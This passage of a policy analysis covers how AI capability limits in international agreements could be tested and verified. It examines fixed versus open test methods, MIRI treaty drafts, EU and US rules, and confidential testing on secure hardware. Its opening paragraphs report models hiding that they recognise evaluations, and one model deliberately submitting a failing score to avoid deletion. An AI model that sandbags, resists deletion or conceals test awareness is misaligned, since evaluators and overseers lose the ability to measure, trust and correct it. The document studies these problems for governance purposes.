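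A model may recognize a test without mentioning it. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80 per cent of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3 per cent of interactions. The previous model identified fewer evaluations but disclosed this more often. An evaluator who relied on the model's account would therefore miss most cases in which it recognized a test.

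Researchers have not settled how much a model's awareness of being tested changes its behavior. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reports that covert harmful behavior increased when researchers removed a model's awareness of being tested. By contrast, OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* reports that models which often reasoned about the test heeded warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Anthropic found that awareness of a test was linked to a specific choice in 43 per cent of audit transcripts for Mythos 5.2. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) criticizes the company for giving little idea of the effect's size or even its direction.

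Sandbagging is the greater worry under a capability limit. IAPS describes a test in which a model worked out all the correct answers and then submitted a failing score to avoid deletion, although nobody had told it to preserve itself. This shows that sandbagging can happen but doesn't establish how often. Evaluators usually see only the score. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, the blogger thezvi worried about possible sandbagging after those models' scores fell slightly on some biological tests. A small fall could just as easily come from chance or a change in training.

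A fixed list makes this problem worse over time. OpenAI warns that a test environment that looked realistic to one generation of models may be obviously artificial to the next. If an annex prevents evaluators from making the test more realistic, each new model will recognize it more easily, even if it has never leaked.

### A limit on a score or a limit on a capability

The effect a new test can have depends on how the obligation is worded, as an example with invented numbers shows. Two states set a limit of 50 per cent on a collection of hacking tasks, and the annex to their agreement specifies the tools and computing time for the test. A developer tests its model under these conditions, gets 35 per cent and deploys it. Eight months later, researchers publish a better harness, and the same model, with no further training, scores 62 per cent on the same tasks. Nobody cheated, and both tests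 used enough tasks to rule out chance as the explanation for the difference.

Suppose the agreement forbids deploying a model that scores above 50 per cent on the annexed test under the annexed method. A model that stays within that limit complies even if it scores 62 per cent in a new harness. The higher score may worry everyone, but the agreement does not limit it.

Suppose the agreement forbids deploying a model that can complete more than half of such tasks, and treats test scores as evidence of this ability. The 35 per cent score underestimated the ability the parties agreed to limit, and the 62 per cent score is a better estimate. The model already had the ability when the developer deployed it, although nobody had yet shown this.

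An open-method clause makes sense only with the second wording. Under the first, a result from the new harness would have no legal effect unless the parties also applied the 50 per cent maximum to it, which would change the limit itself. If the harness added 27 points to every model's score, the limit would in effect fall to 23 on the old method, and a model that had lawfully scored 30 would become unlawful without an amendment. Under the second wording, a closed list of methods would prevent the inspecting party from using good evidence of a violation if it came from an unlisted method.

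OpenAI's safety rules already define a level of hacking capability without tying it to a particular benchmark. *GPT-6 Astra goes critical and OpenAI keeps the key* (2026) describes this level, called "Critical". A model reaches it if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many hardened systems without a person guiding each step, or can plan and carry out an attack on a protected target when given only a goal. Because the definition names no benchmark, OpenAI could use tests that did not exist when it wrote the rule in 2023.

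The agreement would need to define "can". Many models could do more with enough extra training, and a government with a large budget could probably raise some harmless ones above the limit. The agreement would have to state how much effort counts, for instance by including any method that a user with the same access could apply for less than a certain sum. Those methods would include retraining for a model with published weights, but might include only prompts and tools for an online service. The parties would also have to decide how to treat a developer that had relied on an honest score of 35 per cent. They could require the developer to restrict the model from then on without treating the earlier deployment as a violation.

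A compromise is to forbid any model that can score above 50 per cent on the annexed tasks by any method. This rule accounts for better elicitation and is less open to dispute than a general description of hacking ability, but the tasks would still leak and saturate.

### The case for keeping the list fixed

Developers have good reasons to prefer a named test. Before starting an expensive training run, a company wants to know what would make the model unlawful. With a fixed test and method, it can run the same check as its rival's inspectors and get roughly the same score. If the agreement instead limits capability itself, the company could pass every known test and still learn a year later that its model was over the limit.

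Fixed tests make it possible to compare models over time. OpenAI runs the same sets of tasks on successive models to see whether known problems are getting worse. In the study that found a gap between tests and real use, models that scored higher on the tests still tended to do better in practice, so even a test that models recognize can be useful for ranking them. ARC Prize keeps its standard harness to compare different companies' models on equal terms, and it now publishes results from both harnesses with clear labels. Revising a test can change the effect of a limit based on its scores. After FrontierMath was corrected, the rankings stayed similar but scores rose, so a limit of 50 per cent would have become stricter. But a closed list would have kept the errors in place until the parties agreed on an amendment.

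The most serious objection to open methods is that a government could, without faking anything, choose a test to get the verdict it wants. Suppose each of 20 sound tests has a 5 per cent chance of wrongly putting a compliant model over the limit, and the errors are independent. The chance that at least one test does so is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64 per cent. A government could run all 20 in private and present the one that supports its accusation. It could not do this with a test that both sides had fixed in advance, although each side would have negotiated for favorable tests. An open-method clause could require a government to register each test before running it and report every result. That would work for inspections, but nobody could check how many tests the government had already run at home on a model it had downloaded.

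## AI agreements and rules that leave the test method open

Several texts on AI already leave the choice of test open, although they differ greatly in legal force. The European Union regulates the most advanced models by law and offers companies a voluntary code for complying. The White House Accord of September 2026 is a voluntary commitment. The most far-reaching text is a proposal, which no government has adopted, to let an international agency test models by methods it chooses.

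### An agency that chooses its own tests

In 2025 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book arguing that superhuman AI built with anything like present methods would lead to human extinction. The book's website hosts *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*. Its drafters write that they are neither policymakers nor well versed in international law. The draft's main limit is on compute. Under *Article IV*, states would ban training runs above 10²⁴ arithmetic operations and report runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ in advance to a new International Superintelligence Agency.

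*Article XIII* lets the agency test the models produced by this declared training. The agency determines the methods and may update them. Its officials run the tests at its own facilities or in monitored data centres. The article names no tests and has no procedure for adding one. It leaves the method even more open than paragraph 74 of the IAEA's model agreement, which requires that a method be technically feasible.

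The agency decides what to disclose about its tests. Officials from the parties "may be informed which tests are conducted", and the agency "may provide a summary" of the results. The agency could therefore test a company's model without telling that company's government which tests it ran or how the model scored. The head of the agency may release details to governments or the public only if doing so may be necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

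This secrecy protects the questions well, but it gives the inspected state much less chance to check the inspectors' work than it has in chemical weapons inspections, where inspectors must let their hosts check their equipment and comment on their findings. The draft bars states from accessing each other's models without the owner's permission, which protects companies from foreign rivals but does not stop the agency from asking questions unrelated to the treaty.

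The tests would help the agency decide whether to revise the limits on training, chip cluster size, chip use and research. They would not show that anyone had broken the treaty. A developer whose model did alarmingly well on a new biology test would still be in compliance if it had kept to the compute limit and the other rules. This avoids the problem with score limits, where a harder test can quietly change the obligation. A test result can lead the agency to lower the compute limit, but the agency has to do so openly.

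Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) write in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, a later MIRI draft, that they would prefer to limit training by the capabilities of the resulting model. They chose to limit compute instead because nobody can confidently predict a model's capabilities before it is trained.

*Article IV* of the first draft lets the agency pause a training run, or a whole class of runs, if its monitoring indicates "worrisome AI capabilities or behaviors". The draft does not define "worrisome" or tie it to any test. An unannounced evaluation of a half-trained model could therefore stop a company's work even if no one found a violation. The company's government could raise a dispute with the agency's Executive Council, but *Article IV* itself provides an appeal only for delays in reviewing a planned run.

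There is also a gap in what the agency may test. *Article XIII* covers models from declared training, which includes any further training of a model that existed before the treaty. An older model that nobody trains again seems to fall outside the article, even if someone finds a way to make it much more capable. Scher and colleagues want officials to watch for such advances, such as new prompting methods that make an old AI much better at some critical test, but their own version of the article has the same gap.

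### Chips that stay off until someone can check them

The draft treats chips differently. Article VII lists six ways to check how data centres use them: on-site inspectors; tamper-proof cameras; measurements of power, heat and network traffic; mechanisms built into the chips; declarations by the operator; and rerunning declared work to check the declarations. The methods "may include, but are not limited to" these six, so this is an open-method clause with examples.

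Under *Article VII*, if the agency judges that current methods cannot give enough assurance, the owner must switch the hardware off, and inspectors or approved devices must confirm that it stays off. The owner then loses money every day the data centre is idle, so it has good reason to help find a method the agency trusts. Inspected parties usually lack this incentive. Under the Open Skies Treaty, for example, a state that blocks a new sensor loses nothing and limits what its rival can see.

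A similar rule for capabilities would bar developers from deploying a model until some accepted test had given enough assurance that the model was within the limits. The rule would discourage obstruction, but assurance would be much harder to reach than when an inspector confirms that a chip has no power, because no evaluator can show conclusively that a model lacks a skill. A cautious agency could therefore keep every strong model off the market indefinitely. The rule would need a standard of proof that an honest developer could meet.

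*A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* also lets states use their own methods. Its Article X repeats the ABM Treaty's three rules on national technical means almost word for word, and its definition of those means includes "cyber" tools as well as satellites. But the draft omits the ABM Treaty's exception for current construction practices, so a company accused of concealment could not defend itself by saying it had always worked that way.

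### Who approves a change of method

Under Article III of the first draft, the agency's technical secretariat proposes changes to "technical definitions and safeguard protocols", and an Executive Council of 15 states decides on them. The five permanent members of the UN Security Council have seats, and the other ten members are elected. If the Council has not reached consensus after 24 hours, it decides by a majority of the members present and voting. Since the quorum is ten, six votes could approve a new way of checking chips. No member has a veto, so the Council could approve the change even if the inspected state is a permanent member and votes against it.

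That is far faster than the roughly seven years digital cameras took to reach an Open Skies aircraft. It may be too fast for governments to examine an unfamiliar method, especially governments with few specialists of their own.

Article III covers changes needed to carry out Articles IV to X, but not Article XIII, on testing models. The most natural reading is that officials may adopt a new model test without any vote. However, the Council oversees the secretariat and approves its recommendations, so a vote may be required after all. If the first reading is right, a new kind of camera in a data centre would require a vote, while a new test of whether a model can help make a pathogen would not. The drafters probably accepted this difference because the tests only inform later decisions, but it is harder to justify once a bad result can lead to a pause.

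The agency's head can also change compute limits, cluster sizes and the boundaries of restricted research immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The changes lapse after 30 days unless the Council approves them. This emergency power does not cover verification methods, so an urgent new check on chips would have to wait for the Council.

### A later draft with two vetoes

In November 2025, Scher and colleagues proposed a less centralized coalition in place of the agency. Its Executive Council initially has two members, the United States and China. The Council makes its own decisions by consensus, and each member can veto any decision of the Coalition Technical Body, which does the work of the earlier secretariat. This proposal seems to be MIRI's current text. MIRI's *Summary* (2026), published in May, refers readers to it, and it also appeared in conference proceedings in July as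 Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026).

The article on testing models barely changed in the second draft. The technical body still chooses and updates its methods, and governments still "may be informed". But the general veto means that the United States or China, the two states with the most advanced models, could block any test or method by objecting to it, while every other party has to accept what those two allow. Under the first draft, any state with a suspect model could be outvoted, if the matter came to a vote at all.

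Scher and colleagues defend the structure on the grounds that it reflects power, since no AI agreement would work without both countries. They think a technical body can still act quickly if its decisions stand until a member vetoes them. They want the methods for checking chips to stay flexible because AI changes fast and unexpected developments could make existing methods useless. The veto could defeat that purpose, because a member could block a new method just when it would reveal something.

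Another change might make the veto less damaging. Inspectors from both countries must approve every monitored training run in writing. If China refused a test that the United States thought essential, American inspectors could refuse to approve the next Chinese run. Each government would have to consider what it might lose by refusing. This could produce bargains over tests, or it could halt permitted training in both countries.

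The later draft also requires the technical body to share information about declared runs with both governments so that they can do their own checks. The first draft withheld this information from other parties unless the agency found a violation. Under the later draft, the two governments would learn more about what they were verifying, but their companies would have less protection from a foreign rival.

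### Europe's moving standard

Article 55 of the EU's AI Act legally requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to evaluate them with protocols and tools that reflect the state of the art. The European Commission's *GPAI Code of Practice* has a chapter on safety and security for this small group of companies. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes the Code as a voluntary tool for complying with the Act. A company that doesn't sign the Code must still meet the legal duty some other way.

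The European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025) does not set a fixed list of tests. Signatories recognize that they will often have to adopt "at least the state of the art", but they may use something less advanced if it can conclusively rule out the risk. Developers of strong models therefore have to update their tests as methods improve, while a simpler test can be enough for a weak model.

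The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) summarizes the elicitation requirements for signatories. Their methods must minimize both under-elicitation and deception by the model, and must match what likely misusers could do and how the developer expects people to use the model. These methods can include changing the model's computing time, tools, prompts and surrounding software, or training it further.

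This wording covers the hypothetical model that scored 35 per cent in one harness and 62 per cent in a better one. Once the better harness was known and available to likely attackers, a developer that kept using the old one would probably fall short of the Code, even if the Code had not been amended. The Code also calls for open-ended testing, without a fixed set of tasks.

The developer initially chooses the method and reports its evaluations to the Commission's AI Office. Independent evaluators also take part, with exceptions. The AI Office does not have to approve a test beforehand, but it can find the work inadequate, and the EU AI Act lets the Commission evaluate a model itself. A company can contest a decision in court, but it cannot veto the Commission's choice of method as a state could under the Open Skies Treaty.

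This works because the Commission has authority over the companies that sell in Europe. No institution has similar authority over the United States and China. If an agreement between them required "state-of-the-art" tests, someone would have to define that term. Much of the published work comes from American and British organizations, so China might object, as developing countries did to automatic updates of the nuclear suppliers' export list. A government might also keep a better test secret, and it is unclear whether a method that hardly anyone has seen would count as state of the art.

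### A treaty that leaves testing to each state

The Council of Europe's convention on AI binds the states that ratify it, once it is in force for them, but leaves them nearly all decisions about testing. Each state must have measures to identify, assess and reduce the risks that AI systems pose to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. Where appropriate, these measures include requiring tests before a system's first use and after significant changes. The convention does not specify which tests to use or who should run them.

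Each state reports to the other parties on how it is carrying out the convention, within two years of joining and periodically after that. It does not have to announce a new test, and the other parties have no procedure for objecting to one. These terms are reasonable for a treaty that asks governments to regulate AI at home. But they offer little to a government worried about a rival's cyber weapons, because states need not apply the convention to activities that protect their national security, and national defence is outside its scope. The open method lets each state use any test it likes on systems in its own jurisdiction, but does not give it a right to test another state's systems.

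### American tests behind closed doors

In June 2026, President Trump's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directed US agencies to design a voluntary framework under which developers could submit models to the government before release. According to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity* (2026), the agencies also had to develop a classified process for measuring cyber capability and set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model". Participating developers would give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before releasing it to other trusted partners.

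The agencies, including the National Security Agency, choose the benchmark and do not have to publish it. A company's most effective way to object is to decline to take part. CyberScoop's *Trump administration releases scaled-back AI executive order* adds that developers have significant influence over which models are covered, and that confidentiality rules protect what the government learns from testing. The government's test and the company's model can therefore both stay secret from the public, which is close to what an AI treaty would need. But this arrangement applies within one country, where the company has at least some reason to trust the evaluators.

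The government also kept the framework itself confidential. In August, Nolan (2026) reported smaller labs' complaints in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren't happy*. In September, Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other advocates asked the President to publish the framework, arguing that the rules for reviewing frontier models must be public. Keeping the framework secret is harder to defend than keeping the benchmark secret, because knowing who chooses the questions and how to appeal would not help a model pass.

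On September 29, Trump and leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The administration uses "Super Intelligence" to mean AI. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes the accord as voluntary. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes the accord's four layers of control. Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment, sets up an internal team to check the monitoring, hires an independent auditor or evaluator, and has a board committee oversee the other three layers.

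Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the accord does not appoint a common auditor or specify a testing method. The companies are to meet regularly and set standards together, so they would write the basic rules for their own tests. An outside auditor is to assess whether a company's "controls, monitoring, and detection are operating as intended". The auditor could do that properly, and confirm that the company had run all its planned hacking tests, without assessing whether those tests were any good.

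In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump’s AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former US negotiator of security agreements with private companies criticizes the pact's wording. The signatories "believe" that each company "should" implement the four layers, which makes a breach impossible to prove. The negotiator finds the firmer word "will" only in the promise to meet and set standards, so the companies have committed themselves more clearly to updating their methods than to using them.

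Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* reports that the companies have since agreed to hire external auditors by December 31, 2026, and to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by January 31, 2027. The auditors may therefore start work before the standards they are supposed to apply are in place. No foreign government has a role in the process, and an auditor's report goes to the company's own board committee.

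### Institutes that test together

Government AI institutes have some experience of agreeing on test methods across borders. In November 2024 the American, British and Singaporean institutes tested Meta's Llama 3.1 405B in the first joint testing exercise of the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. Members later tried out tests in several languages and tests of AI agents. The institutes take part voluntarily, and the results have no legal effect on the developer.

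The participating institutes choose the method together, and any of them can decline to take part. If the model's weights are public, the institutes don't have to ask the developer for permission or tell it about the test.

Such exercises can reveal differences in how two teams run the same test before anything important depends on the score. The 1988 nuclear experiments did this between rivals. China was not a founding member of the AI network, so mostly friendly governments have agreed on the network's methods, and China may still distrust a method that Britain and Singapore both trust.

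| Text | Status | Who picks the method | Who must be told | Who can object |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First MIRI draft, model tests | Proposal | The agency | Nobody | No set procedure beyond the general dispute process |
| First MIRI draft, chip checks | Proposal | Secretariat, with Council approval | Council members | Council members, by voting; no veto |
| Later MIRI draft, model tests | Proposal | Technical body | Nobody | The United States or China, by veto |
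| EU Code | Voluntary means of complying with a law | The developer, to a moving standard | The AI Office | The AI Office, if the work is inadequate |
| Council of Europe convention | Treaty | Each state, at home | Other parties, in general reports | No procedure for other states |
| US order of June 2026 | Binding on agencies, voluntary for companies | Federal agencies | No duty to publish | A company, by not taking part |
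| White House Accord | Voluntary commitment | Each company and its auditor | The board committee | No outside body |
| Joint testing | Voluntary cooperation | The institutes together | Whoever they agree to tell | An institute, by not taking part |

### An illustrative clause

The illustrative clause below combines features of these texts with the older arms-control procedures. No government or organization has proposed it. It assumes an agreement that states its capability limits in words and has an agency to run tests and a council of member states to oversee the agency.

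1. A test result is evidence of what a model can do. No test defines a limit under this agreement.
2. The Agency may use any method in the Annex and any method that the Council has accepted under paragraph 4.
3. To propose a method, the Agency shall send all Parties a description of the capability it measures, its format and scoring, the tools and computing time it allows, the access it needs, and sample tasks. The Agency may keep the other tasks secret if independent reviewers certify that they measure only that capability.
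4. The Agency may use the method after 30 days unless a Council member objects. If one does, the Council shall decide within a further 14 days by a two-thirds majority. The Party whose model the Agency first intends to test may speak but not vote.
5. Acceptance of a method gives the Agency no new right of access to models, computers or places.
6. Before each test, the Agency shall register it with the Council and give the inspected Party a cryptographic commitment to the tasks. It shall send that Party every result, and the Party may attach its comments.
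7. A Party that refuses an accepted method for which the Agency already has access shall not deploy the model concerned until it accepts that method or another that the Council considers equivalent.
8. The Council shall review the Annex every six months and remove methods that no longer give useful evidence.

Paragraph 4 treats silence as acceptance, as the START commission did, and puts disputes to a vote, as in the first MIRI draft. It allows at most about six weeks. That is slower than the draft's 24 hours, but it gives a government time to consult its own experts. Paragraph 5 keeps the IAEA's distinction between a new method and a new place to use it.

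Paragraph 7 is a weaker version of the rule that chips stay off until someone can check them. It discourages refusal without requiring the agency to prove that a model is harmless. But a state could abuse it by proposing one burdensome test after another to keep a competitor's model off the market. The independent reviewers could stop improper questions, but they might not stop a proper test that took three months. A real clause would need to limit the time and expense of each round of testing.

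The voting rule would not work for the two rival states with the seventh test, because the suspected government could not vote, leaving its accuser to decide alone. The two states could give some council seats to people from other countries whom both had accepted before any dispute arose. If they could not agree on such people, they would have to return to deciding by consensus. They might then give both a reason to agree, for instance by letting neither deploy a new frontier model until they had agreed on how to test it.

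## Running a new test on a model its owner keeps secret

The illustrative clause gives an agency the right to run a new test, but the agency can do little with that right unless it has somewhere to run the test. A company will not copy the weights of its best model onto a rival's computers, and the rival will not put unused test questions on the company's, so the weights and questions have to be loaded onto a machine that neither side can read or control alone. Researchers have proposed several ways to do this, and since 2025 they have built small versions of some of them.

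### A confidential test, step by step

Suppose one of the two governments in the opening case wants to run the seventh test on a model from the other country. The owner is the company that built the model, backed by its government.

The owner first gives the inspecting party a fingerprint of the model's weights and of the code that runs them. It has to make this commitment before it learns anything about the test, or it could pick a weaker version of the model for it. The safest time is during training. *A system overview for near-term, low-trust AI compute verification*, a working draft about rival states, suggests that developers commit to every saved version of a model and to the training data used between versions, without revealing any of it.

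The inspecting party then commits to its tasks and hands over the program that will give them to the model and score the answers. Keeping the program separate from the tasks lets the owner read the whole program while the tasks stay secret. Baker and colleagues point out that the approved program can allow a test to query the model without allowing it to read individual weights.

Next, both sides load their files. *Attestable Audits* (Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues, 2025) describes a working version of this step. A machine starts up from published software, creates an encryption key internally and sends a signed statement of the software it is running. Each side checks the statement and encrypts its file so that only this machine can open it. The machine decrypts both files and recalculates their fingerprints, which the two sides can compare with the commitments.

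The test runs with no connection to the outside, so if the task is to break into a company network, the simulated network has to be inside the facility. When the run ends, the result leaves the facility in a form that both sides agreed on beforehand, such as one score per test, with a signed statement that links the scores to the two fingerprints. In the working draft's design, a simple optical part splits the outgoing signal so that both sides receive the same message.

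Machines break down by accident, but a device can also be rigged to fail at chosen moments, so that each failure reveals one yes-or-no fact about the secret data to its maker. The working draft therefore proposes that the two sides agree on how many faults to tolerate before they investigate.

Finally, the two sides erase or seal whatever is left. Neither side can see whether the other's equipment kept a copy of a deleted file, so deletion alone is not enough. One method under study is to fill the machine's memory completely with random data and then request the values at random positions. If the machine returns the correct values fast enough, it has no room left for the old contents. The working draft estimates that this would take tens of minutes for the working memory of a group of servers and hours for their solid-state drives. Experiments are at an early stage, so the first inspectors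 might prefer to shred the drives.

### What the scores give away

A test must release some information to be useful, so the owner has to accept some disclosure, but it can calculate the maximum. A message that can take N different values carries at most log₂ N bits. A whole-number score from 0 to 100 can take 101 values, so it carries at most about 6.66 bits. 200 tests that each report one such score therefore release at most about 1,330 bits, which is 166 bytes, or a sentence or two of ordinary text.

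Transcripts can release far more information than scores. A model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words. If it chooses each token from a vocabulary of about 131,000, one token can carry up to 17 bits. Two hundred transcripts of 1,000 tokens each could release up to 3.4 million bits, over 2,500 times as much as the scores. Ordinary prose carries much less, but an owner who distrusts the test has to plan for the maximum.

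Neither amount is nearly enough to hold the model's weights. A model with a trillion 8-bit weights takes up 8 trillion bits, and the transcripts could hold less than a millionth of that. But 3.4 million bits is 425 kilobytes, enough for a long written account of how the company trains its models. A rival could also use the transcripts as worked examples to train its own model.

The owner can ask for coarser results. Rounding scores to the nearest ten reduces the total to about 690 bits, and reporting only a pass or fail for each test reduces it to 200. But with pass or fail results and a pass mark of 50, the inspecting party could no longer tell a model that scored 12 from one that scored 49. The total also grows when tests are repeated, so a monthly round of 200 scored tests would release up to 16,000 bits a year.

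Baker and colleagues suggest another way to reduce how much information the output can leak. An owner that knows which tests will run can predict part of the output, so only the unpredicted part could leak information. This works poorly with secret tasks, since the owner cannot predict scores on questions it has never seen. The better the inspecting party hides its test, the more the owner has to rely on a limit on the number of bits in the output.

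However, limiting the amount of information released does not limit its value. The key to an encrypted file is often 256 bits long, so 1,330 bits could hold five keys, and one might unlock a copy of the entire model. The facility should therefore hold no keys or other secrets that the test doesn't need. An honest test result can also be the most sensitive information released. Reporting whether a model can break into well-defended systems on its own takes only one bit, and a government may care more about that bit than about any of the company's trade secrets. No equipment can keep that result secret, because the agreement exists to disclose it.

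### Is this the model people use?

A reassuring score means little if the company serves a different model to its customers or the military. Scher and Thiergart propose that secure hardware calculate a fingerprint of the model's weights and code during the test and again wherever the model runs, so that an inspector can compare the fingerprints. To confirm that the model came from a declared training run, inspectors could repeat the last part of that run and check that it produces the same weights. In November 2024, Scher and Thiergart considered the problem solved in principle and expected a usable version in one to four years.

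However, changing even one weight changes a model's whole fingerprint, and developers often alter a model between outside testing and release. Many also serve a compressed copy, which is cheaper to run. Schnabl and colleagues deal with compression by having the secure machine make the compressed copy and sign a statement that it came from the original. For other changes, Scher and Thiergart suggest a tamper-resistant log that could show that the deployed model differs only slightly from the tested one. Someone would still have to decide how large a difference to allow, since a short round of further training can change a model's abilities a good deal. A simpler rule would be to repeat the test after any change that is not on an agreed list.

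The software around the model also matters. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service with a published policy that lists the approved versions of the model, the software that runs it and its system prompt (the standing instructions it receives before each conversation). An AI agreement could set the approved versions of all three in the same way, but it could not do this for tools that customers add themselves.

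Even if the fingerprints match in one data centre, a different model could be running in another, so the inspecting party needs a way to check ordinary use without reading it. In the working draft, small devices on a data centre's network cables turn all passing traffic into fingerprints. Both sides store the fingerprints, but only the owner keeps the traffic itself. Later, the inspecting party picks stretches of traffic at random, and the owner must load them into a sealed facility, where computers rerun the work with the declared model and compare the outputs. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) gives a schematic design for the recording device, which would sit where the data centre connects to the outside world.

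Random checks are good at catching substitution on a large scale. If a share f of the work does not match the declarations, the chance that n random checks find at least one case is

1 − (1 − f)ⁿ

If one request in 100 goes to an undeclared model, 300 checks have about a 95 per cent chance of detecting it. If one in 1,000 does, the chance falls to about 26 per cent. The checks would soon catch a company that secretly served a forbidden model to the public, but they might miss a government that used one for a single operation. Checks on known data centres also cannot find data centres that have been kept secret.

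Some comparisons take less computing time than rerunning the work. *TOPLOC* condenses the numbers inside a working model into a compact record, which a checker can compare with its own run. In its developers' experiments, it detected every change of model, prompt and numerical precision, with no false alarms. The checker needs the model's weights, so Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, rules out such methods for customers of a closed model, but a sealed facility would already have the weights.

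Proof of which model version is running may be available before anything else an agreement would need, because companies have their own reasons to want it. *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026), a report on a meeting of over 100 researchers and engineers, describes such proof as feasible with current methods and commercially useful. A developer could use it to detect an insider who had tampered with its model.

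### Secure chips

Some processors can run a program in a protected area that even the computer's operator is not supposed to be able to read. In a process called attestation, the processor then signs a statement that a particular program ran on particular data.

Schnabl and colleagues ran the procedure above on Amazon's version of the technology, using 500 prompts from each of three public benchmarks. They tested a small model, a compressed Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters (weights). It produced 1.84 tokens a second, compared with 202 for the uncompressed model on an ordinary graphics chip. Nearly all of this slowdown came from the lack of a graphics chip in the protected area. On the same number of ordinary processor cores without protection, the model produced 2.04 tokens a second, so the protection itself reduced the speed by only about a tenth. Schnabl and colleagues estimate that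 a production version on suitable graphics chips might cost about five times as much as unprotected testing.

The compression matters more for a treaty. The protected model answered 51.4 per cent of general-knowledge questions correctly, against 58.9 per cent for the uncompressed one. Schnabl and colleagues attribute the gap to the lower precision and a shorter context. A gap of that size could put a model's score below a limit that the uncompressed model would exceed. Larger protected machines would help, but according to the workshop report, the current technology is typically unsuitable for the largest models, whose weights fill several terabytes.

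Secure chips can run almost any new test, as long as both sides have approved the program. New tasks for an approved program need no new review of its code, but a new kind of test usually needs a new program, which the owner will want to read first. Further training can also run as an approved program. However, evaluators often decide what to try next after seeing the last result, and Scher and Thiergart warn that it would be complicated to specify in advance which code such a test may use and what the evaluators may see.

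The main weakness is that everyone has to trust the maker of the chip. Most high-end AI chips come from American designers, and a Chinese company would have good reason to ask who else holds the keys. Even an honest maker's chips can be insecure. Baker and colleagues report that individual researchers on low budgets have repeatedly defeated the hardware protections of leading companies, and that Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technologies. Some such flaws can't be fixed after the chip is made. In 2026 MIRI still thought that existing chips might not withstand attacks by a well-resourced state.

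Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same test on hardware from several makers, so that each party can rely on the result from the maker it trusts. This makes a false result less likely but a leak more likely, because any one machine could expose the model. Britain's AI Security Institute has tried out confidential tests on such hardware with Anthropic and OpenMined, a group that builds privacy software. These partners had far less reason to attack one another than rival states would.

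### A site that both sides guard

The alternative is to rely on physical security more than on the chips. Baker and colleagues describe an arrangement in which the inspecting party supplies, guards and operates the computers, so it can trust the results. The owner doesn't have to trust the computers, because it controls the room around them and they have no way to send anything back to the inspecting party. The owner's staff limit what leaves over the cables, supervise the operators, check everyone on the way out and can line the walls with metal to block radio signals.

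The working draft proposes adding three small computer clusters, one from a supplier the owner trusts, one from a supplier the inspecting party trusts and one from a third party. All three get the same inputs, and a result is released only if they agree. The data travels over one-way optical links, which both sides can take apart because they contain no logic. The draft advises against trying to build a processor that two rivals can both trust. According to the draft, thirty years of work on nuclear inspection equipment produced no such processor beyond extremely simple chips.

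This route is the most open to new methods. The site can run any program, and training the model further or examining its internal activity creates no new access problems, because the weights are already there and stay there. Someone has to pay for enough hardware to run a frontier model, and possibly for three times that much, but the test can run at close to normal speed on the faster machines.

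Getting three clusters to agree is hard because computers round numbers as they go, and different chips may add them up in a different order, which occasionally changes the next word a model writes. The draft proposes logging the details that affect rounding, such as the type of chip, the software versions and the number of requests handled together, and then reproducing the arithmetic exactly. Its author has done this for Qwen3 4B, a model far smaller than any that governments worry about. A hacking test that lasts many hours would be especially hard to reproduce, because one different word early on could make the runs diverge.

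Nobody has yet built a complete site of this kind, but its parts are mostly ordinary. Friendly governments could run a pilot without waiting for a treaty.

### Proofs that hide the weights

With a zero-knowledge proof, the owner can show that the model it committed to gave a certain answer to a certain question, without revealing anything about the weights beyond what the answer reveals. The inspecting party checks the proof on an ordinary computer and needs no guards or chips in the owner's building.

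Until recently, this took too much computing to be practical for large models. An earlier system, VerInf, took 14.3 hours to prove 1,000 tokens of Llama 4 Maverick, a 400-billion-parameter model, according to Infobae's *Anthropic creó un sistema que permite comprobar qué modelo de IA escribió* (2026). In November 2026, Anthropic released a prototype, FlashProve, that handles the same model at about 110 tokens a second on one graphics chip, or 1,000 tokens in about nine seconds. Help Net Security's *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (2026) reports that the owner spends 39 minutes preparing the model, which covers about 16 million requests. A proof for a 1,024-token request is about 19 megabytes and takes a checker 17 seconds to verify.

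FlashProve's developers proved the protocol secure in the proof-checking language Lean, and they supply a slow verifier with the same guarantee. The fast verifier lacks that guarantee but agreed with the slow one on every test proof. Two governments could each write a verifier from the published specification, which is much easier than agreeing on a chip.

Three other prototypes appear beside it here.

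| System | Model | Speed | Cost compared with ordinary running |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attestable Audits, by Schnabl and colleagues | Llama 3.1, 8 billion parameters, compressed | 1.84 tokens a second | About 110 times slower and 48 times dearer per token than a graphics chip |
| FlashProve, by Anthropic and partners | Llama 4 Maverick, 400 billion | About 110 tokens a second | 72 to 94 times the graphics-chip time |
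| Sable, by Solberg | Qwen2.5, 32 billion | 4,096 tokens in 92.5 seconds | 41 to 50 times the running time; 6.4 cents per 4,096-token request |
| FlashProve-Next, by Song | Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 450 seconds for one proof | Normal service continues; proofs follow later on a sample of the work |

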